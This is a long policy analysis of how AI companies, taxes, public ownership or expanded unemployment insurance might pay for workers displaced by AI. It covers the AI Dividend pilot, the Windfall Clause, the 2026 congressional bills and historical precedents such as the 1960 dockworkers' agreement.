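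The funders reply that independent bodies run the programmes. "This is an independent effort," Raimondo said at the launch of RAISE US. PYMNTS reports that its advisory board includes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the economists David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson and Raj Chetty. The RAISE US policy lab, which studies the labour market and recommends solutions, takes no corporate money. The OpenAI Foundation's grants to local charities are unrestricted, and grantees can use any company's AI tools or none.

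OpenAI has also funded research that could lead to policies that would cost it money. One of its August grants went to the Tax Foundation, a research group that will assess ways to tax an economy with more AI. Another went to the Windfall Trust, a think tank that runs working groups on economic policy for AI. Malde was about to join the Windfall Trust when he made his case for income support. OpenAI argued that technology companies should not make these choices alone, and that independent researchers should be free to challenge its assumptions.

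This fairly answers the charge that sponsors will dictate the findings. An economist of Autor's standing has little reason to protect Amazon, and a union president has good reason not to. It is less convincing on whether sponsors will influence which pilots are run. The rule against corporate money covers the policy lab, but most of RAISE US's budget goes to pilots, which companies can fund. An advisory board can object to a plan but does not usually control the spending. RAISE US does not disclose the size of each gift, so outsiders cannot judge how much losing one large donor would hurt it.

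RAISE US says it will judge its programmes by whether workers land and keep good jobs. That standard is demanding and sensible for a training course, but it would miss much of what a stipend is for. If a recipient kept up with the rent for a year but was still looking for work at the end, RAISE US would have to record a failure.

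## The case for voluntary payments by AI companies

One AI company could fund the AI Dividend's whole $3 million goal with a single decision, while a law requiring AI companies to pay displaced workers could take years to pass. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) argues that a far larger voluntary scheme likewise needs only individual companies to agree, whereas a major tax reform needs a political majority.

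Legislation can be slow, as the bills listed in What We Will's grant application show. A federal bill to spend $20 million on pilots of portable benefits, which workers keep when they change jobs, died in committee in January 2025 without a vote. A New York bill for a surcharge on companies that replace workers with AI was still in committee a year later. By then, someone laid off in May 2025, when legislators last amended the bill, would have used up 26 weeks of unemployment insurance. But a voluntary payment is faster only if a company agrees to make it, and by early December 2026 no large AI company had publicly agreed to make one for the AI Dividend.

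Some of the companies forecast the job losses themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says he warns about displacement so that policymakers and the private sector can prepare for it (Fortune, 2026). When RAISE US launched, Andrew Anagnost, who runs the design software company Autodesk, said that "every company with the capacity to contribute has a responsibility to step forward", according to the Rockefeller Foundation. A company that expects its products to put people out of work can't later call the harm a surprise, and it has time to set money aside. Still, people who agree that workers need help may disagree about who should pay. Amodei has suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

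The organisers' reason is more practical. They see the pilot as a test, and de Boer reports in *Laid Off by AI?* that they will follow recipients through 2027 to inform policy. Fifty people are too few to show reliably whether the stipend helps them find work, but enough to show how staff can check a claim of AI displacement, how long an application takes and which kinds of help people use. A public agency would need to know this if it had to start paying displaced workers soon after a law passed.

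### The AI Pledge for Humanity

AICV described the pilot's request for money as a test of whether technology companies would act on their stated commitments to displaced workers. Scott Santens, who has campaigned full-time for UBI since 2013, launched a public campaign based on the same idea in 2026. In *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why*, he lists AI leaders who have said that something like UBI may be necessary, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Hardly any have paid for it. The exceptions he names are Sam Altman of OpenAI, who put $14 million of his own money into a three-year pilot, and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, who gave tens of millions of dollars to pilots and research. Santens thinks inaction is itself harmful, because if the people building AI predict mass job loss but don't prepare for it, everyone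 else will assume there is no hurry.

His pledge has two tiers. Founding signatories publicly commit part of their income or wealth to UBI pilots, unconditional cash programmes and campaigning. People without money to commit can sign a petition urging those who profit from AI to contribute. The pledge also rests on the claim that it is fair for everyone to share the gains from AI, because AI companies trained their models on everyone's writing, art and research. This argument supports a public AI dividend, since it applies as much to a nurse whose job is safe as to a laid-off copywriter. But signatories also promise to support guaranteed income pilots, and the AI Dividend could qualify as one.

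No major AI company has signed. In June 2026, the list of founding signatories on Action Network's *The AI Pledge for Humanity* had just over 100 entries, all in the names of individuals. They include Andrew Yang, who ran for president on a basic income platform, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Cort herself. Only 14 entries give a percentage of income, ranging from 0.25% to 90%. Only Cort's entry lists AI Commons as an organisation to support. Action Network's counter showed 1,099 signatures on the petition by 22 November, which puts little pressure on companies of this size.

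Declining to pay is also weaker evidence of insincerity than Santens suggests. Musk has said the federal government should send the cheques, and Altman no longer thinks UBI is a good plan, according to Business Insider. Neither contradicts himself by not funding a private pilot. Declining would be stronger evidence of insincerity from someone who makes the narrower claim that people losing work now need an income while they look for more. The OpenAI Foundation has come close to saying this, so its first grants for economic support will reveal more about its sincerity than its silence about one small charity.

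Santens writes that private money cannot fund UBI at sufficient scale, and that doing so will require wealth taxes, corporate taxes or some other public mechanism.

### The Windfall Clause

Someone who signs Santens's pledge can stop paying at any time. The proposed Windfall Clause would be harder for a company to abandon. The company would sign a contract to donate a fixed share of any enormous profits from AI, before it had a serious prospect of earning them. The money would go to the common good, particularly to addressing harm done by the AI that earned it. O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at the University of Oxford, suggest that it could pay for retraining or act as "unemployability insurance" for people who lose their jobs to automation.

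The trigger for payments depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe defined a windfall as profits above 1% of that total. The proposed scale starts at 0.1%, with a token rate. Small early payments would show that the company meant to honour the contract and would reveal problems before large sums were due. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

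The paper's worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. All amounts are in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share owed | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
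| above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

At today's gross world product of roughly $110 trillion, payments under the Windfall Clause would start at $110 billion of annual profit, a level only a handful of companies have ever reached. A company that made $150 billion would owe 1% of the $40 billion above that threshold, or $400 million, enough for about 33,000 year-long stipends at the AI Dividend's rate. However, it could argue that it owed nothing, because the clause is meant for profits that depend on economically transformative AI, and much of its income might come from advertising or phones. The rate would rise to 20% on profit above $1.1 trillion, more than any company has ever made in a year.

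Signing early has a low expected cost because the company may never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their example, after which it would owe $488 billion every year. They put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in 2019, discounting future payments at 10% a year. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives about $1 billion, which is still modest for a company that might one day earn trillions.

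The low expected cost also makes signing easier to defend legally. Directors of American companies have to act in the company's interests, but courts usually defer to their judgement about donations and assess a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block in 2005, the year investors valued the whole company at $100 million, and he made more than $5.3 billion when he exercised them. That gain doesn't make the original grant excessive. Companies also have a reason to sign early, because the expected cost rises as large profits become more likely. The leading AI companies would be promising much more today than they would have in 2019.

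No AI company is known to have adopted the clause. It has "mostly sat on the shelf", according to Valenti, a product manager who has proposed his own version, with payments starting at 0.25% of gross world product. OpenAI made a related commitment in 2019, when it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company. The stake may be worth more to the public than the cap would have been, but the change shows that a company can renegotiate even a formal promise about future profits before any money is due.

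A simpler drawback for someone who lost work in 2026 is that the clause's 20% rate would not apply until a company earned more than $1.1 trillion in a year. AI can displace many call centre workers before that happens.

### Paying when competitors don't

A company that pays alone takes on a cost that its rivals avoid, and it would also be paying for harm that others caused. For example, a copywriter's clients may have switched to any of several AI models, and the clients keep the savings.

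This hardly matters for the pilot, because $3 million would not change any large AI company's prices or research, but it would matter in a national programme. Supporting a tenth of the people in Goldman Sachs's count would cost $250 million a year. If OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Anthropic split that equally, each would pay about $36 million a year, but a single willing company would have to pay the full amount.

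Companies could get round this by each promising to pay if the others do. Rivals have already joined a common fund, RAISE US, but it keeps individual donations private. A conditional promise only works if each company can see what the others gave, so a fund for stipends would have to publish each company's contribution.

O'Keefe and colleagues require that signing leave a company able to compete with those that don't sign, so their rates stay low until profits are vast. Even then, before tax, a signatory in the 20% bracket would keep 80 cents of each extra dollar, while a rival that had not signed would keep the whole dollar to invest. Delaying the cost reduces this disadvantage, but only a rule that binds every company would remove it.

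### What earlier pledges delivered

Large corporate pledges often include much less cash than the headline amount. In June 2019 Google pledged $1 billion for housing in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of this, $750 million was the value of land Google already owned, which it planned to convert from office use to at least 15,000 homes within ten years. The other $250 million was an investment fund to help developers build 5,000 affordable homes. A separate $50 million was for grants to nonprofits working on homelessness and displacement. In November 2023 Google and the developer Lendlease ended their agreement to build on the land, with most of the homes still unbuilt.

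The racial-equity pledges that followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020 were much larger but had a similar make-up. In August 2021, the *Washington Post* found that the 50 biggest American public companies and their foundations had committed $49.5 billion. Of this, $45.2 billion was loans and investments from which the companies could profit, more than half of it mortgages. Only $4.2 billion was grants. Companies confirmed that they had paid out at least $1.7 billion, about 3% of the amount pledged, although many of the pledges still had years to run.

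Some companies did deliver quickly. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, promised $30 billion over five years in October 2020 and reported nearly $29 billion of progress by the end of 2022. Most of the promise was lending and investment, which are a bank's normal business, and $2 billion was philanthropy. Paying stipends to displaced workers is not part of an AI company's normal business. Workers can't pay rent with land, a loan fund or credits for an AI model, so only the cash portion of a pledge to the AI Dividend would be useful.

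Cash gifts can also stop. A company whose share price has collapsed will look for savings, and a donation that no contract requires is easy to cut. The same downturn may put people out of work, so the money could disappear just when more people need it. The value of donated shares is uncertain from the start. Nolan (2026) points out that a donated stake in OpenAI would have no agreed market price until the company went public. Payments under the Windfall Clause would be unreliable too, because they would fall along with profits.

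The organisers of a pilot could protect participants by enrolling each person only once their full award was in the bank. If a company paid $3 million in advance, 250 people could count on a year of stipends even if its shares then lost value. Advance payment would not guarantee funding for a second group, though, and a permanent programme would need either a large endowment or a source of income that donors could not withdraw.

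### Goodwill and the pressure for a law

A gift of $3 million would be a cheap way for a large AI company to look responsible. The company could point to the 250 recipients whenever a legislator proposed a tax. Some critics already think talk of basic income serves the same purpose. The New Republic called one AI founder's assurance that redistributed wealth would look after laid-off workers "cavalier at best, an easy way to dismiss worries".

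The Windfall Clause paper gives this worry some support. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that sharing the gains widely would reduce popular pressure for "drastic responses" to economic upheaval, which they count in the clause's favour. Someone who thinks a heavy tax on AI companies is the right response would see the same effect as a danger. The paper also suggests that the contract could relieve a company of its obligations if the combined cost of donations and taxes passed some reasonable threshold. A signatory could then argue that it was already paying enough. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be the better policy overall and hope that promoting the clause would lead people to consider taxes more seriously.

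Santens answers the objection with a pledge that commits signatories to build political support as well as to give. He writes that anyone serious about UBI will recognise that personal giving and supportive policy go together, and that nobody can credibly back a shared dividend "while lobbying against the means to fund one". The AI Dividend's organisers could apply the same standard by publishing each corporate donor's position on the relevant bills next to the size of its gift. A company that gave $3 million while opposing a tax that would cost it $300 million would then get little credit for the gift.

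There is no direct evidence on whether gifts to a cash pilot weaken support for a law. If anything, the history of the Fund for Guaranteed Income suggests that they strengthen it. Private donors backed the fund's first programme, in Compton, and by 2024 governments supplied about 70% of the fund's contributions and grants. The private programme did not prevent this public funding, though it may not have caused it.

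### Taking money from the companies it criticises

The conflict is sharpest for What We Will, because it organises against layoffs at companies that might become its donors. Amazon is the clearest case. What We Will has already held a call for laid-off Amazon workers, and its grant application had named Amazon as a possible first company for the group's crisis support. The application also describes collecting workers' severance agreements to find unfair terms and plan pressure campaigns. If Amazon were paying for the stipends, the group would have to weigh each campaign against the risk that recipients would lose money they needed for rent.

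Research on other nonprofits suggests this risk is real. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied comments on proposed US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Soon after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, that nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company, and its comments were closer to the company's than other nonprofits' were. Some of this may be because companies chose groups that already agreed with them. But a worker centre has good reason to worry in either case, since it could lose its independence or lose the money to a friendlier group.

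Outside money is normal for worker centres. The National Domestic Workers Alliance got 95% of its $28 million in revenue from foundations in 2024, according to the same application, and it has won new legal rights for domestic workers in several states. What We Will expected 98% of its first-year income to come from foundations and 2% from members. By the fifth year, it hoped to get 8% from dues and the rest from government funding, contracts, grants and licensing. None of these plans relied on gifts from AI companies. A foundation can also have views about how its grantees campaign, but it is not usually the employer in the dispute.

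The pilot's structure offers a partial solution. The Fund for Guaranteed Income could take the companies' money and spend it only on stipends, while What We Will paid for its organising from dues and foundation grants. RAISE US already has a similar rule for its policy lab. Payment in advance would also help, because a donor could not then threaten to stop the stipends during a campaign.

The organisers would also have to refuse any condition that limited criticism. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, ruled against broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. That ruling concerns employers and their workers, so it probably would not cover a grant agreement between a company and a charity.

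Even with these safeguards, a company could decline to renew its gift after a hostile campaign. The organisers could avoid that risk by relying on foundations instead. An opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy has urged foundations to help workers deal with AI. Foundation grants could keep the stipends going, but the AI companies would then pay nothing.

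## The case for taxes, public ownership and public insurance

A tax would make companies pay whether or not they liked the people spending the money, so a worker centre could campaign against Amazon without putting anyone's rent at risk. Their competitors would have to pay too. "We can't expect corporations to help us out of the goodness of their hearts," Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

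A year of stipends for everyone in Goldman Sachs's count would cost $2.5 billion, and no company has offered displaced workers anything close to that in cash. This is another reason to make contributions compulsory, but supporters of compulsion disagree about whether to collect the money as a tax, take it as shares, or expand the existing unemployment system.

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sorts possible taxes partly by who would pay them: data centre operators, chip importers, data brokers, AI companies, or employers who automate. He argues that the AI boom benefits from favourable tax treatment and contributes little to public revenue, and that job losses would shrink the tax base further. The tax research group ITEP compares the present with the Industrial Revolution, when lawmakers were slow to share the gains and public pressure eventually led to the corporate and personal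 income taxes.

### Taxes on AI use, revenue and profit

The most detailed of the new taxes is in the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay either a tax on the value of their tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes, or a tax on their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment.

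For example, a company with $10 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth $12 billion would pay $300 million, because the tax on its revenue is larger than the $240 million tax on its tokens. Calculating the tax both ways presumably stops a company from lowering its bill by giving AI away with other products. At 3%, about $8.3 billion of taxable revenue would raise $250 million, enough to pay a year of stipends to a tenth of the people in Goldman's count.

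The bill would spend the money on creating jobs rather than on stipends. A new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor would give grants for jobs in fields such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the jobs must offer at least 30 hours a week, health cover and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Someone like Dean Grey, who had applied for hundreds of jobs, might prefer one of these to a year of cheques, but a copywriter who could soon find work in her own field might do better with cash while she looked.

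Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on 24 September, would create three taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising revenue, AI use, and the "excess profits" of AI companies. The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. That advance would fund 2.5 million year-long stipends at the AI Dividend's rate, but Kelly would divide the fund among several purposes, including paid service jobs that lead to careers, help for small businesses, and unemployment benefits worth at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks. Kelly's office did not tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise.

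Some of the bill's supporters come from the industry or work closely with it. In a collection of endorsements from Senator Mark Kelly's office, Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, says companies that bring in AI should pay to fix the harm it causes. Gina Raimondo also endorsed the bill, even though she runs RAISE US on voluntary contributions from AI companies.

The tax on AI use has a design problem. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill puts a price on computational processing but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. That is roughly 1,700 English words, while a detailed image can easily take up a megabyte, a hundred times as much. If the tax were based only on the size of a model's output, a company would pay far more for a birthday card illustration than for a legal memo that replaced a day of a junior lawyer's work. A tax on revenue avoids this because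 customers generally pay more for the memo.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, proposed a tax on AI use in April 2026 as part of his campaign for Congress. His plan, the AI Dividend, is a public AI dividend and has no connection with the pilot of the same name, which had begun paying people a month earlier. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores compares his plan to fire insurance. Payments would start only after a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, or fast productivity growth without matching job growth. The money would then go to direct payments to Americans, training and education, and public oversight of AI.

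Bores's triggers would catch some harm that the unemployment rate misses. A graduate who gives up looking for a first job is no longer officially unemployed, but does lower the participation rate. However, Bores does not give thresholds for the triggers, and people would argue over them. Participation also falls when a population ages, so before anyone was paid, statisticians would have to separate retirees from people who had given up looking for work.

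Besides the token tax, Bores wants the government to hold warrants in leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a share costs $200 today, the government might hold the right to buy it at $500. That right would be worth $300 if the share rose to $800, but nothing if it rose only to $450. Bores expects prices to rise that far only if AI replaces a great deal of human labour, so the money would arrive when people needed it. But cheap AI models could displace many workers while competition keeps every company's profits low, in which case the warrants might pay nothing.

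He would also change the tax code, which lets companies write off investment in AI but charges them payroll taxes when they hire people. This may be the easiest part to defend to someone who dislikes new taxes, because it removes an existing advantage for machines. Saunders writes in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, two writers on AI policy, also want to stop favouring machines over workers. They reject basic income and public stakes in AI companies. They would instead raise the corporate income tax on all industries and pay firms to keep hiring junior staff.

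### A 50% public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would have the public own half of the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A new company would owe the tax once it reached that size. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public would get a share of the AI business.

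Like Santens's pledge, the U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* rests on the idea that AI belongs partly to everyone. The bill calls AI a public resource, so people could get a share without showing that they had lost a job to AI.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. A 5% annual dividend would pay out $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people.

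A displaced call centre worker and a manager who kept her job would therefore each get about as much in a year as the AI Dividend pays in a month. Paying everyone $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and use up the fund in less than two years. But a year of stipends for everyone in Goldman's count would cost $2.5 billion, only 0.7% of the planned dividend. A fund on this scale could pay for both the planned dividend and the stipends if Congress set aside a small part for people who had lost work.

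It is less clear where the $350 billion in cash would come from. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reported that many of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. That is true, but an unprofitable company is unlikely to pay its shareholders a dividend. An article for the LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, suggests regularly selling some of the shares. Selling 5% of the fund each year would produce the planned payments at first. If share prices didn't rise, after ten years the fund would have shrunk to about $4.2 trillion and the yearly payment to about $610 a person.

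Ownership would also give the public some control. A commission of seven, nominated by the president from a list provided by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Saunders sees a conflict of interest. The government already regulates AI companies and buys from them, and if it also depended on their share prices to pay every citizen, it would have a reason to treat them leniently. A commissioner asked to slow down a profitable product would know that doing so could shrink the next year's cheques.

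Public stakes in companies now have support on the right as well as the left. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made 30 investment deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, and that Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support owning AI stock too. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, adds that income from the existing stakes goes back to the government without any defined use, and that he knows of no rule that would direct AI income to people who lose work. Without such a rule, the government could own half of OpenAI without any of the income reaching those people.

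Sam Altman, who helped pay for an earlier basic income pilot, has also moved towards public ownership. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of AI computing power. He argues that people should own part of what AI produces, so that their income grows with it. When he met Sanders in June, he agreed that the public should have equity in AI companies but said he could not support a 50% stake. He has a point about growth, since a fixed $1,000 loses value as prices rise, but people with rent due need money they can spend now.

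### Larger unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance can help much sooner. It already operates in every state and pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, so neither the worker nor the state has to prove that AI was the cause. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, favours expanding this system along with means-tested aid, which goes to people with low incomes and few savings.

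Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the main bill of this kind, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, on 23 October 2026, with Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. The bill would set federal minimum standards for benefits, cover more kinds of workers and let people claim for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

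The longer benefits would rarely be available. National unemployment has reached 8.5% in only four downturns since the Second World War, and it was around half that in 2026. Many of the AI Dividend's first recipients had been out of work for more than a year even though national unemployment was low. For people like them, the minimum standards and wider coverage would matter more than the longer benefits.

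Kelly's increase in unemployment benefits would help such workers sooner. At 75% of wages, someone who earned $40,000 a year would get about $577 a week, or $15,000 over 26 weeks. That is more than the $12,000 the AI Dividend pays over a full year, but the insurance ends after six months. Benefits also rise with past wages, up to any maximum, so a laid-off software engineer would get more than a laid-off call centre worker. Graduates looking for a first job have no past wages to insure and would still need means-tested aid.

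Employers already fund state unemployment benefits through payroll taxes, and those that lay off more people generally pay higher rates. A company that replaces its call centre staff with a chatbot therefore already pays a little of the cost, but the company that sold it the chatbot does not. Expanding benefits through higher payroll taxes would make hiring people more expensive, which is the opposite of what Bores wants. Kelly's plan avoids this by taxing technology companies to pay for better benefits.

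States may also struggle to deliver more money quickly. Many still use old computer systems that took months to implement the pandemic's emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments, as Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) recounts. Replacing these systems would help people who lose their jobs for any reason, so it is worth doing even if AI displaces fewer people than forecast. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace, and how fast, is no excuse for failing to pass measures that can help workers today.

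### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers it | Who receives the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores's public AI dividend (April) | AI companies, through a token tax, warrants and tax changes | falling participation, squeezed wages, or productivity growth without jobs | the public, training programmes, AI oversight | campaign plan, never a bill in Congress |
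| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund (June) | AI companies with over $200 million in sales, in stock | reaching that level of sales | everyone | introduced, no co-sponsors by late September |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (August) | large AI companies | applies from 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | people hired into grant-funded jobs | introduced, three named sponsors |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund (September) | the largest technology companies | no unemployment threshold reported | unemployed workers, trainees, people in service jobs, small businesses | introduced, no co-sponsors by late September |
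| Wyden's unemployment bill (October) | the public unemployment system | longer benefits at 8.5% unemployment | unemployed workers | introduced, three co-sponsors |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The bills' chances should improve, because Democrats won both houses in November and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and Democrats had not agreed on a single plan when Roll Call surveyed the proposals in September.

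Bores will not be there to argue for his, because he lost his primary. Leading the Future, a political group funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent more than $7.6 million against him (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). He has since started a nonprofit, Who Decides, which raised its first $10 million by September and aims to unite groups that campaign on AI around a common agenda.

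### What company leaders accept

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing down what it would accept. At about 5% unemployment, its framework recommends wage insurance, better training, and investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would automatically extend unemployment benefits in every state. It notes that extended benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work.

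At 10% unemployment, Anthropic also proposes monthly payments for people who have used up their unemployment insurance and for new entrants to the workforce who cannot find a job after a documented search. The AI Dividend is paying almost exactly these groups. Anthropic thus accepts the need for such a payment, but at an unemployment rate more than double that of 2026.

New taxes appear only at the framework's highest level, when unemployment passes its historical peaks. That could mean the postwar record of just under 15%, set in April 2020, or the Great Depression's rate of about 25%. Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes, and levies on AI use measured by tokens, computing power or revenue. The company says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario.

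Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has been somewhat more specific. In 2025 he suggested a levy of about 3% of AI revenue, the same as the starting rate in the House bill. In 2026 he supported taxing "relevant companies" if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Saunders also quotes his practical argument to other wealthy people that if they do not support a good version of AI taxation now, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

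Others in the industry support a tax without waiting for a crisis. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its use of AI tokens, according to Osmonbekov. DuckDuckGo buys AI services, so it would pay the tax as a customer. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a cheque but has not supported the wealth tax that Sanders suggested to pay for it.

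Bores told Axios that companies which believed their own warnings would support his plan, and that otherwise those warnings were "window dressing". But a company can accept a tax in principle and dislike his version. Leading the Future's spending against him doesn't show that the industry opposes a public AI dividend either, because it was reacting to the AI safety law he co-wrote in New York, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that backed him. A better test would be whether the companies support a particular bill. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Fortune asked whether they backed the proposed taxes or public ownership.

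### Dockworkers and musicians

Workers have sometimes made an industry pay for displacement without a new tax. In October 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union, led by Harry Bridges, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented shipping companies and port employers. The agreement let employers bring in machines and drop old work rules, such as limits on the weight of each load. In return, employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year for five and a half years, $29 million in all, or roughly $300 million in today's money.

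The money paid for security and retirement. Employers could not lay off fully registered dockworkers because of machines, and if machines reduced the available work, the fund would guarantee them 35 hours' pay a week. A man with 25 years of service could retire at 65 with $7,920, or leave up to three years earlier and take the sum as $220 a month. The agreement gave much less to casual and partially registered workers, who were often the first to lose hours.

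Trade grew in the 1960s, partly because of the war in Vietnam, and the employers never had to pay out on the wage guarantee. In 1966 the union divided the unused money among its members, who each got more than $1,000. Productivity on the docks rose quickly, and employers saved far more than the fund cost them. The next agreement raised the retirement payments but dropped the guarantee, shortly before shipping containers eliminated much of the remaining work. The union won back a weekly pay guarantee after a long strike in 1971 and 1972.

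In August 1942, James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered members to stop making records. Film soundtracks had already put thousands of theatre musicians out of work, and he wanted record companies to pay for the live work that recordings replaced. Decca settled in 1943, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on a $2 disc. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts.

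In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. Musicians stopped recording again in 1948, and the settlement that December moved the royalties to a trust with an independent trustee. That trust, the Music Performance Trust Fund, still pays for free concerts. By the late 1950s it was receiving several million dollars a year, but it never restored the steady theatre jobs. Recording musicians in Los Angeles complained that royalties from their work were paying other people, and some left to form a rival union in 1958. In the 1960s the original union redirected part of the money to the musicians who had made the records.

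Saunders argues that a concession people have fought for binds the giver more firmly than a gift. Both funds fit this claim, but he also raises the best counterexample. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance from above to weaken the socialists, and it lasted. Saunders concludes that a concession lasts if the state is strong enough to enforce it against the people who pay for it. The musicians' fund also lasted partly because a trustee outside the union took it over.

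Most people displaced by AI could not copy Bridges or Petrillo. Dockworkers could close the ports and musicians could stop the supply of new records, but a laid-off copywriter has no work to withhold, and OpenAI was never her employer. The former Oracle employees asked for better severance after losing their jobs, and the company refused. Unions can bargain from a stronger position before layoffs, as the dockworkers did. But an agreement like the dockworkers', which protected fully registered men, would protect people who already have jobs and leave out graduates looking for their first.

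### Who would bear a levy

Companies can pass the cost of a tax on to their customers. After France introduced a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large companies in 2019, Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3%. Google added a 2% charge to advertising in Britain after a similar tax began there. An American tax on AI revenue would probably raise prices in the same way, at least where customers had few alternatives.

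A levy passed on to customers would still partly serve its purpose. If a bank replaces call centre staff with AI, it keeps much of the savings, so there is a case for having it pay part of the levy. But a charity using AI to translate leaflets would also pay more, as would a laid-off worker paying for AI help with job applications. Taxes on excess profits and transfers of stock are harder to pass on, because they do not raise the cost of serving one more customer. Shareholders, who include pension savers as well as billionaires, would bear most of the cost of Sanders's plan.

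A tax on AI use could also slow its adoption, though only slightly at 3%. A company that spends $20,000 a year on AI in place of a $50,000 employee would pay another $600 if the seller passed on the whole tax, and it would still save more than $29,000. A tax this low would therefore raise money without protecting many jobs. Protecting more jobs would take a tax high enough to hold back good uses of AI too, such as faster medical research. Some people would welcome a slower pace, and Anthropic would support rules to manage how fast AI displaces workers if unemployment reached about 10%. It insists that such rules bind every company, because any firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

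Companies might also move abroad. Congress could limit this by taxing sales to American customers wherever the seller is based, as countries already do with digital services, so that moving servers or headquarters wouldn't change the tax owed. Downloadable models are harder to tax, since a company can run one on its own computers without buying tokens. A higher tax on paid services would make this more attractive. Sanders's 50% stake creates a stronger incentive to leave, or never to start in the United States, because investors in a young company would expect to lose half their holding once its sales passed $200 million.

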